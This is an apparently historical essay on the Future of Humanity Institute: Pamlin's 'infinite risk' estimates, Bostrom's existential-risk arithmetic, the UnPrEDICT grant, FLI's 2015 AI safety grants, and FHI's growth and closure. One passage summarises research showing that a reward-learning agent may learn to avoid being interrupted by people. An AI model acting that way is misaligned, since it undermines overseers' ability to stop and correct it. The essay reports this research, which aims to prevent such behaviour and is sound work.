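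Pamlin called AI the risk "where least is known" and pointed out that many of the people behind the estimates were passionate about the subject. A range from zero to 10 per cent accurately reflects that ignorance but gives a policymaker little to work with. Its upper end is also well below the 24 per cent average that the Oxford conference group gave in Müller and Bostrom's survey, though that question assumed that human-level AI would arrive. Pamlin complained that nobody could simulate even a simple version of the kind of AI he had in mind. Researchers can now experiment on highly capable systems, so they have evidence that he lacked.

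### Multiplying by infinity

Pamlin used the standard formula, in which risk is probability times impact. Putting infinity into it gives:

unknown consequences: 0.1% × ∞ = ∞

super-volcano: 0.00003% × ∞ = ∞

The first outcome is more than 3,000 times as likely as the second, but both products are infinite. Halving either probability leaves its product infinite, so the formula does not reflect improvements in safety. The problem also extends to activities that are not on the list. An international conference has a minute chance of spreading a virus that ends civilisation, so its risk is infinite too.

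Pamlin anticipated part of this, writing that the term was not literal and that "nothing in reality can be infinite". One can then treat all the worst outcomes as equally bad and rank them by probability alone, as his table allows. But he also claimed that "no positive gain can outweigh even a small probability" of an infinite impact, which follows only if the loss really is infinite. Taken seriously, the claim would rule out AI and synthetic biology altogether, although Pamlin denied wanting to stop them.

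For anyone who needed a finite number, he estimated humanity's value in dollars. He assumed 6 billion people per generation, each living 100 years, over 50 million years, which makes 3 quadrillion people. He valued each life at $28 million and put the total at $86 sextillion. The correct product is $84 sextillion, but the error hardly matters because the assumptions are so rough.

### Bostrom's finite version

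Bostrom had already made a similar argument without infinity in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). In his most modest case, a billion people live on Earth for a billion years. If each life lasts a century, that is 10⁹ × 10⁹ ÷ 100 = 10¹⁶ lives. Cutting existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) is then worth 10⁸ (100 million) lives.

Bostrom's most ambitious case includes minds that run on computers throughout the reachable universe, for a total of 10⁵⁴ years of life, or 10⁵² lives of a century each. He gave this figure a 1 per cent chance of being right, which leaves an expected 10⁵⁰ lives. Cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰, would then save an expected 10³⁰ lives. Bostrom's published answer was a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10²⁰, so he understated the result by a factor of ten billion.

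Putting a finite number on the loss makes it possible to compare risks. If 10¹⁶ lives are at stake, Pamlin's probabilities imply that halving the chance that nuclear war has an infinite impact would save an expected 250 billion lives, while eliminating the super-volcano risk would save 3 billion. By this measure, a government with money for only one of them would choose to reduce the nuclear risk.

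The finite version counts people who will never be born as a loss comparable to the deaths of people who exist, which many philosophers reject. It also needs reliable estimates of very small changes in probability, but nobody can tell whether a given act lowers existential risk by 10⁻²⁰ or raises it by the same amount. If the conclusion stays the same even when an estimate is off by a factor of ten billion, the calculation adds very little support for it. The argument is much stronger for changes that somebody could plausibly estimate, such as a cut of one in ten thousand.

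### Why "infinite", and how people took it

Pamlin chose the word "infinite" because he thought ordinary economics failed at this scale. Cost-benefit analysis puts a price on losses, but prices are meaningless if nobody is left to pay them. Economists also discount the future, treating later losses as smaller, which can make extinction in a few centuries look trivial. He also found faults in the other names he considered. "Global catastrophic risk" could mean anything from a few thousand deaths upwards, "existential risk" was an academic term for a wider category, and "apocalyptic risk" sounded religious. He called "infinite risk" the "least bad" choice for some purposes and left the naming to others.

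Pamlin quoted two earlier writings that count against his approach. The economist William Nordhaus had warned that if people did not discount distant dangers at all, "most of us would dissolve in a sea of anxiety". The risk analysts Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick had argued in 1981 that multiplying probability by damage hides the difference between a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance, and that a single number is "not a big enough concept" for risk. Pamlin agreed with Kaplan and Garrick that the whole range of outcomes should be shown, which undermines the formula he started from.

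The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Challenges Annual Report 2018* (2018) replaces the term with "global catastrophic risk" but keeps the formula of probability times impact. In another report, Oxford researchers set a finite threshold, covering threats that could kill at least 10 per cent of the world's population, according to IFLScience.

Newspapers mostly treated the list as a forecast. The Independent's *The 12 terrifying ways researchers think human civilisation is most likely to end* (2015) was typical, and Science Times' *12 ways the world could end according to oxford university* (2015) also described the twelve risks as the "most likely" ways. Pamlin had written that none of the twelve was likely to lead directly to an infinite impact and that some physically could not. He had also advised against dramatic language, though his own phrase "the possibility of oblivion" lent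 itself to dramatic headlines. A researcher at Japan's NLI Research Institute (2015) noticed that the Japanese press was presenting the list as twelve scenarios for human extinction, and doubted that "extinction" suited every item.

Press coverage distorted the numbers more than the wording. The Financial Times' *Twelve ways the world could end* labelled the infinite-impact figures simply "probability", so nuclear war appeared with 0.005 per cent. IBTimes UK reported a 10 per cent chance of nuclear war within a century and attributed this to the authors, but the summary published by the Global Challenges Foundation attributes that figure to "some estimates" by other people. The two outlets' figures therefore differed by a factor of 2,000, and neither matched the 5 per cent that Pamlin gave for a war bad enough to reach the threshold. IBTimes UK also had climate change and nuclear war "topping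 the list", although the risks were simply listed by their four groups.

### What was wrong with the precautionary principle?

Pamlin's claim that no gain can justify even a small chance of catastrophe is an extreme form of the precautionary principle. Six months later Bostrom won €2 million from the European Research Council (ERC) to find an alternative to that principle. The Oxford Martin School's *€2 million for research into decisions on catastrophic threats* (2015) announced the grant on 25 August. The project was called UnPrEDICT, short for "Uncertainty and Precaution: Ethical Decisions Involving Catastrophic Threats".

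Bostrom's first objection was that the research needed to answer the scientific questions can itself be dangerous. The project's entry in CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, gives two examples. In gain-of-function research, scientists alter a virus, for example to make it spread more easily, to learn which natural strains might cause a pandemic. If the altered virus escaped from the laboratory, it could start the kind of pandemic they want to prevent. Geoengineering experiments, which test ways of deliberately cooling the planet, might disrupt the climate. Caution therefore seems both to require such experiments, because ignorance is dangerous, and to forbid them, because the experiments are dangerous too.

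This is a serious problem for strong versions of the principle, which ban an activity until somebody shows that it is safe. It is less serious for weak versions, such as the one governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, under which a lack of full certainty does not justify delaying cost-effective protection. But weak versions give little help in deciding whether to allow the experiment.

His other objection was that the principle ignores moral uncertainty, meaning doubt about what matters and how much. Suppose a technology will cause €1 trillion of damage in 100 years. Discounted at 1 per cent a year, that damage is worth about €370 billion today. At 5 per cent, it is worth less than €8 billion, a nearly 50-fold difference. By comparison, if scientists think the damage could be anywhere from half to double their estimate, the range is only fourfold. The choice of discount rate depends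 partly on how much people owe to future generations, which no experiment can settle.

### The plan

UnPrEDICT's first step was to apply voting theory to moral uncertainty. CORDIS does not specify a voting rule. For example, a decision-maker could be choosing whether to ban a gain-of-function experiment, allow it under strict controls, or allow it freely. Each moral view would get votes in proportion to the decision-maker's confidence in it.

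| Moral view | Confidence | Order of preference |
|---|---|---|
| Future people count as much as present people | 40% | ban, controls, free |
| Helping today's patients comes first | 35% | free, controls, ban |
| Imposing a risk is acceptable only with safeguards | 25% | controls, ban, free |

Following the view with the most support leads to a ban, while comparing the options in pairs leads to controls, which beat a ban by 60 to 40 and free research by 65 to 35. The pairwise result changes to a ban once confidence in the first view passes 50 per cent. The plan also called for finding the parameters that make the largest practical difference, such as the confidence in the first view in this example.

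Voting also gives no extra weight to a moral view for counting 10⁵² future lives, whereas in an expected-value calculation that view would overwhelm every other. The drawback is that a mild preference counts as much as a strong aversion to extinction.

The next step was to combine this with ways of handling factual ignorance, of which the plan named three sources:

- **Information hazards** are true findings that could do harm if they spread, such as instructions for making a deadlier virus.
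- **Anthropic shadow** is a bias in the historical record. Nobody is left to study a past that ended in extinction, so survivors may underestimate how likely such disasters are.
- **Model uncertainty** is the chance that the calculation itself is wrong. Suppose a model puts a danger at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the model is flawed and the true danger is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the model's figure.

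As a last step, Bostrom's team would turn the theory into practical principles through three case studies on geoengineering, dual-use biotechnology (research that can be used for good or harm), and automation and machine intelligence.

### The results

The EU's last account of the work, CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 4*, is dated April 2020 to March 2021. It describes a mid-2020 workshop as upcoming, so the team probably wrote it near the start of that period. By then information hazards had replaced geoengineering as a case study, although geoengineering had been one of Bostrom's main examples of why the principle fails. The team described the new decision framework as something the project would deliver later.

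The EU's CORDIS record for *Uncertainty and Precaution* lists 14 publications, none with a title that mentions voting, geoengineering or a replacement for the precautionary principle. On moral uncertainty, the team pointed to a paper by Bostrom and two colleagues on what people with different values might all want from AI policy, and to a model of how people might behave if they could alter their own moral beliefs. Research on the moral status of digital minds was not ready to publish. The work on factual ignorance went better, producing papers on information hazards in biotechnology and on the natural rate of human extinction. The project developed several parts of an alternative to the precautionary principle, but the EU's record contains no general rule to replace it.

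The closest proposal to a general method for deciding what to do about catastrophic risks covers only dangerous research. In a 2017 paper, Sebastian Farquhar, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Andrew Snyder-Beattie proposed adding the expected cost of an accident to the price of an experiment, for example by making laboratories buy liability insurance. Funders could then judge whether the research was worth its full cost. This works well for gain-of-function research if someone can estimate the risk and an insurer could pay for the damage, but neither condition holds for human extinction.

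Bostrom's main contribution was "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far humanity has drawn mostly beneficial ones, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Nuclear weapons would have been one if anybody could have made them from ordinary materials. Bostrom argued that if the urn contains a black ball, humanity would need far more effective policing and global governance to survive drawing it. He didn't claim to know that it does, or give a rule for how much evidence would justify such powers. Armstrong had counted a worldwide totalitarian state among the twelve risks, so Bostrom's remedy could cause one of them.

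## Where did the money come from, and how much did the institute grow?

FHI won about £2.6 million in grants in 2015. A little over half was the ERC grant for UnPrEDICT, and the rest came from an AI safety programme largely funded by Elon Musk. This money mostly replaced grants that were about to end. FHI probably gained only a couple of people before the end of 2015. It grew by a third in 2016, and faster after it found a larger funder.

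### From a conference to 37 grants

The AI safety programme grew out of a closed meeting that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) held in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of both Skype and FLI, paid for the meeting, and 79 people attended, according to FLI's 2015 annual report, *Making a Difference*. In *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), the online version of Khatchadourian's New Yorker profile, FLI's president Max Tegmark recalls advice to put Valium in the drinks so that nobody would get into a fistfight.

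The participants produced an open letter and a list of research priorities. More than 8,600 people had signed the letter by the end of the year, including heads of AI research at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. Not all of them were endorsing Bostrom's views, since even a researcher who thought superintelligence was centuries away could support a call for "robust and beneficial" AI.

Musk, who had attended the meeting, said he pledged $10 million because of the researchers' agreement. Most of the money was for technical research on AI, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER advisor Elon Musk funds $10M research programme* (15 January 2015).

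FLI then issued a call for proposals on 22 January, took short first proposals until 1 March and full ones until 17 May, and announced the winners on 1 July (Future of Life Institute, *Grants Timeline*, 2015). In March it reported that about 300 applicants had asked for roughly $100 million, when only $6 million was on offer (Future of Life Institute, 2015). Expert reviewers invited about the strongest quarter of them to submit full proposals. After another round of confidential review, a panel met in late June to rank the finalists and chose 37, about one applicant in eight.

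The Future of Life Institute limited its grant competition to research on making AI more robust or beneficial rather than more capable, according to its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015). It gave priority to work that would still matter if AI became much more capable, and it promised to judge proposals by their expected good per dollar. It later told finalists that a $100,000 project had a much better chance of funding than one costing $250,000.

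### The terms and the totals

According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), FLI had to spend Musk's $6 million evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. This was awkward because some applicants wanted money for only one or two years. If the panel had given $500,000 of the first year's money to one-year projects and the other $1.5 million to three-year projects, the three-year projects would have cost $1.5 million in each later year too. FLI would have spent $5 million and had no way to use the last $1 million.

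Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, solved much of this problem by adding $1,186,000, which could pay for shorter projects. It also persuaded many applicants to spread their budgets over more years. In a follow-up about eighteen months later, it estimated that about eight of the 37 projects had not met the standard for funding when it decided to contribute.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) capped overheads, the part of a grant that a university keeps for buildings and administration, at 15 per cent. On a $1.5 million award, at least $1.275 million had to go on the research itself. Under FLI's *Grants F.A.Q* (2015), a committee reviewed every project each year, including those with three-year awards, and could cut or end its funding. The money also arrived as a series of one-year grants, which made it harder for universities to plan and approve new posts. FHI had complained about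 this kind of funding for years.

FLI has published several totals for the programme. FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched* counts Musk's whole $10 million plus Open Philanthropy's contribution, and this total includes about $4 million that FLI kept for later rounds. The same announcement gives about $7 million for the 37 awards. The annual report gives $7.1 million, although the awards it lists add up to $6,704,830. Since $7.186 million was available, FLI may have reported the budget instead of the awards. FLI's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives $6.5 million. Cuts at the yearly reviews could explain that lower figure, but this is a guess. The sum of the listed awards is the best guide to what FLI decided in July 2015.

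### The Strategic AI Research Centre

The largest award, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for the Strategic AI Research Centre. It was 22 per cent of the money awarded and the top of the range FLI had advertised for centres. The next largest, $342,727, went to Stuart Russell at Berkeley.

Bostrom proposed a joint Oxford–Cambridge centre that would develop policies for governments and companies to adopt before AI exceeded human abilities in most fields. The project summary in Kumar's *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom* (2016) cites the precedent of nuclear fission, where policy came after the technology and the delay created catastrophic risks. Safety strategies for superintelligence might take decades to put into practice, so work on them had to start early.

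FLI wanted any such centre to survey the possible policies, from global regulation to company guidelines, and to choose criteria for judging them, such as whether anyone could check compliance. The centre would then forecast how AI would develop under each policy. This was the most ambitious part of the plan, because experts have a poor record of forecasting AI even when they don't have to account for different policies.

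The partners were FHI and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. CSER's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015) says they would receive the money "together" but doesn't give the split. Oxford probably got the larger part, because Bostrom directed the joint centre and FHI advertised three posts for it. Khatchadourian wrote that FHI was about to receive the whole $1.5 million from Musk, which leaves out both Cambridge and Open Philanthropy.

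### The two smaller awards

Owain Evans of FHI won $227,212 to study how an AI could learn what people want from what they do. Existing algorithms assumed that people always choose the best way to get what they want. From somebody finishing a tax return just before the deadline, such an algorithm might infer that the person prefers to do taxes at the last minute. Evans wanted algorithms that allowed for procrastination, impulse and poor planning, and he planned to compare their results with people's own accounts of their preferences. Bostrom had relied in his TED talk on an AI being able to learn human values, and Evans was working on one reason this is difficult.

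Owen Cotton-Barratt won $119,670 to model which AI safety projects should be funded first. Work on near-term problems must happen soon or not at all, while work on distant problems can wait until more people are available to do it. But people also tend to neglect distant problems. Cotton-Barratt planned to estimate the size of such effects and the likely date of human-level AI, then turn the results into advice for funders and policymakers.

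With the centre, these awards total $1,846,882, which matches the $1.8 million that Sandberg gives for FHI's researchers. That figure is a little high because it includes Cambridge's share of the centre, and because FLI listed Cotton-Barratt under the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that shared FHI's offices and promotes using evidence to do as much good as possible. However, the Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015) counts the award as FHI's.

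### Who judged the proposals?

People at FHI helped to run the competition in which FHI won the largest award. According to Open Philanthropy, Daniel Dewey, one of FHI's AI safety researchers, was "highly involved in administering" the competition. Khatchadourian wrote that Bostrom's institute "was helping to evaluate the proposals". Bostrom also sat on FLI's science advisory board. Musk, the main donor, had recommended Bostrom's book and was an adviser to CSER, the other partner in the centre.

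Neither FLI's call for proposals nor its answers to applicants' questions included a rule on conflicts of interest. FLI promised expert review similar to that of the major American funding agencies, which normally don't let reviewers judge proposals from their own institutions. If FLI did the same, FHI's staff had no say over FHI's proposals. But FLI kept the names of its outside reviewers secret, so applicants could not check whether it did.

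FLI expected to give significant feedback on first proposals for centres but not on those for ordinary projects, so its organisers had more opportunity to help a centre's bid. It also said it would invite only one full proposal from any "closely associated group of applicants". Since three people with FHI ties won awards, FLI must have meant this to limit teams rather than institutes.

The best evidence that the panel was fair is the opinion of Open Philanthropy's staff, who attended the final meeting and had access to all the proposals and the panel's written reports. They thought the panel had judged on quality, without unduly favouring either mainstream academics or the existing AI safety field.

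Open Philanthropy had ties to both the review panel and FHI, though. Dario Amodei, then one of its advisers and now the head of Anthropic, sat on the panel. Nick Beckstead took part in its decision to contribute. He had worked at FHI, was still a research associate there and was a friend of Dewey's. Five applicants had current or past ties to FHI. To its credit, Open Philanthropy disclosed these connections itself.

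Open Philanthropy also complained that FLI, while asking it for money, had given the impression that there were more very strong first-round proposals than Open Philanthropy found on reading them. It thought the schedule was too tight and that the pressure to keep budgets small may have driven away strong teams from leading institutions. It also thought deep learning was under-represented among the winners, despite the field's recent successes. Open Philanthropy later added that some applicants had worried about who was on the panel. After a brief review, it doubted that it would have chosen to fund any of the programme's six policy and strategy projects directly. It did not name the six, but Bostrom's centre was presumably one of them.

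None of this shows that FHI won unfairly. It had worked on the long-term future for ten years, its director had written the best-known book on superintelligence, and few other groups could have made a serious bid for such a centre. But FLI should have published a rule on conflicts of interest, because in a field this small the same people could be organisers, advisers and winners.

### How much did the money add?

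A pound bought about $1.56 at the start of July 2015, and a euro was worth about 73p when the Oxford Martin School announced the ERC grant in late August. At those rates, the year's awards were worth:

| Award | Original amount | In pounds |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic AI Research Centre, including Cambridge's share | $1,500,000 | £960,000 |
| Evans | $227,212 | £146,000 |
| Cotton-Barratt | $119,670 | £77,000 |
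| UnPrEDICT, from the ERC | €2,000,000 | £1,460,000 |
| Total | | about £2.64m |

The new awards came to nearly two-thirds of what FHI's main funders had given it over the previous decade, but FHI could not spend the money all at once. If the FLI money lasted three years and the ERC money five, the usual length of such a grant, FHI would have had about £690,000 a year while both ran, roughly its whole budget in 2014. Since the grants behind that budget were running out, the new awards roughly replaced what FHI was about to lose, minus whatever went to Cambridge.

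That December, the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, gave £10 million for AI research, and FHI received part of it. The grant paid for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which the Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015) describes as a collaboration between Oxford, Cambridge, Imperial College London and Berkeley, based in Cambridge. Bostrom said the money would let FHI scale up its own research. Counting the full sum as FHI's would make its 2015 awards look almost five times as large as they were.

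### Was this a rapid expansion?

FHI's reputation grew faster than its staff. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) predicted in July that the grant would make FHI the world's largest research institute working on smarter-than-human AI. By 4 December the Oxford Martin School was saying that FHI was already the largest. Five days later, Sandberg's *Job openings on AI and xrisk at FHI* (2015) advertised four research posts. Three were for the Strategic AI Research Centre, in technical safety, policy and strategy, and one was for UnPrEDICT. Applications closed on 6 January 2016, so nobody could have started in these posts in 2015.

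The Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016* reports growth of one third that year, to around 24 people including research associates, which implies about 18 at the end of 2015. Beckstead's count from April 2014 is 16 with active associates included. FHI therefore gained perhaps two people in twenty months and then about six in 2016. Both counts are rough, but "rapid expansion" fairly describes only 2016.

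The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) hired Jan Leike and Miles Brundage for the centre. Leike worked on reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns from rewards. He soon moved to DeepMind but remained an FHI research associate. Brundage, who had reviewed *Superintelligence* the year before, became the centre's policy fellow.

Other new staff had little to do with the FLI grant. Piers Millett, a former acting head of the UN unit that supports the Biological Weapons Convention, joined to work on biotechnology. William MacAskill and Hilary Greaves came to set up an institute for effective altruism, and a private donor, Luke Ding, offered to pay MacAskill's salary for five years. Three people left. FHI also raised £1.4 million in new pledges during 2016, so it did not rely only on the 2015 awards to grow.

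### What the centre produced

The centre's best-known early publication was a technical paper, "Safely Interruptible Agents" (2016), by Stuart Armstrong and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind. It looks at what happens when people repeatedly stop a machine that learns from rewards. Interruptions affect the machine's rewards, so it may learn to avoid being interrupted. For example, a delivery robot whose owner carries it indoors whenever it rains could learn never to go out. Armstrong and Orseau found a way to interrupt certain learning systems without changing what those systems learn. More than a hundred media articles mentioned the paper. The result is useful but covers only a small part of the control problem, and Armstrong's post belonged to a different programme, so the paper was only partly due to the FLI grant.

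On policy, Bostrom wrote about how openness in AI research would affect the competition to build advanced systems. Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI, drafted a comparison with the development of the atomic bomb. He also presented an early paper suggesting that purely rational competitors would have strong reasons to avoid a reckless race. This conclusion is more hopeful than that of the model of racing teams in the "12 Risks" report, though real governments and companies are not purely rational. The centre held a workshop on the control problem in May 2016, and FHI and CSER ran a four-day workshop on policies for responsible AI development.

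The centre's most lasting result was a research group called the Governance of AI Program. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, worked with FHI on the global politics of AI in 2016 and joined it in 2017 to establish the group. It became FHI's largest team and left the university in 2021 to become an independent organisation.

The programme was slower to develop policies. Bostrom's proposal had promised policies for governments and companies to adopt, but around 2018 Jade Leung, a researcher in the programme, told FLI that the team still lacked "sufficiently robust and concrete policy recommendations" for the near term, according to a later addition to Kumar's page. FHI had a more direct influence through Cotton-Barratt, who gave evidence to a committee of the British Parliament in 2016. The committee cited a submission from a joint FHI project when it recommended a standing commission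 on AI, and the government announced in January 2017 that it would create one.

### Later funding and closure

Open Philanthropy became FHI's most important funder, with grants of £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The 2018 grant was about five times the total of all the 2015 awards. Sandberg describes this funding as unrestricted, so FHI no longer had to fit its research to a funder's project. Its staff peaked at around 40 just before the pandemic, when it was squeezing desks into every available space.

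FHI now had more trouble spending money than finding it. According to Sandberg, the Faculty of Philosophy had too few administrators to hire people quickly, and much of the £13.3 million remained unspent. An FHI administrator invented a unit of work called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, which was the work needed to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it.

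In 2020 the Faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising. Senior researchers and most of a promising younger group left. In late 2023 the Faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg blames "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy", but he does not give the Faculty's reasons.
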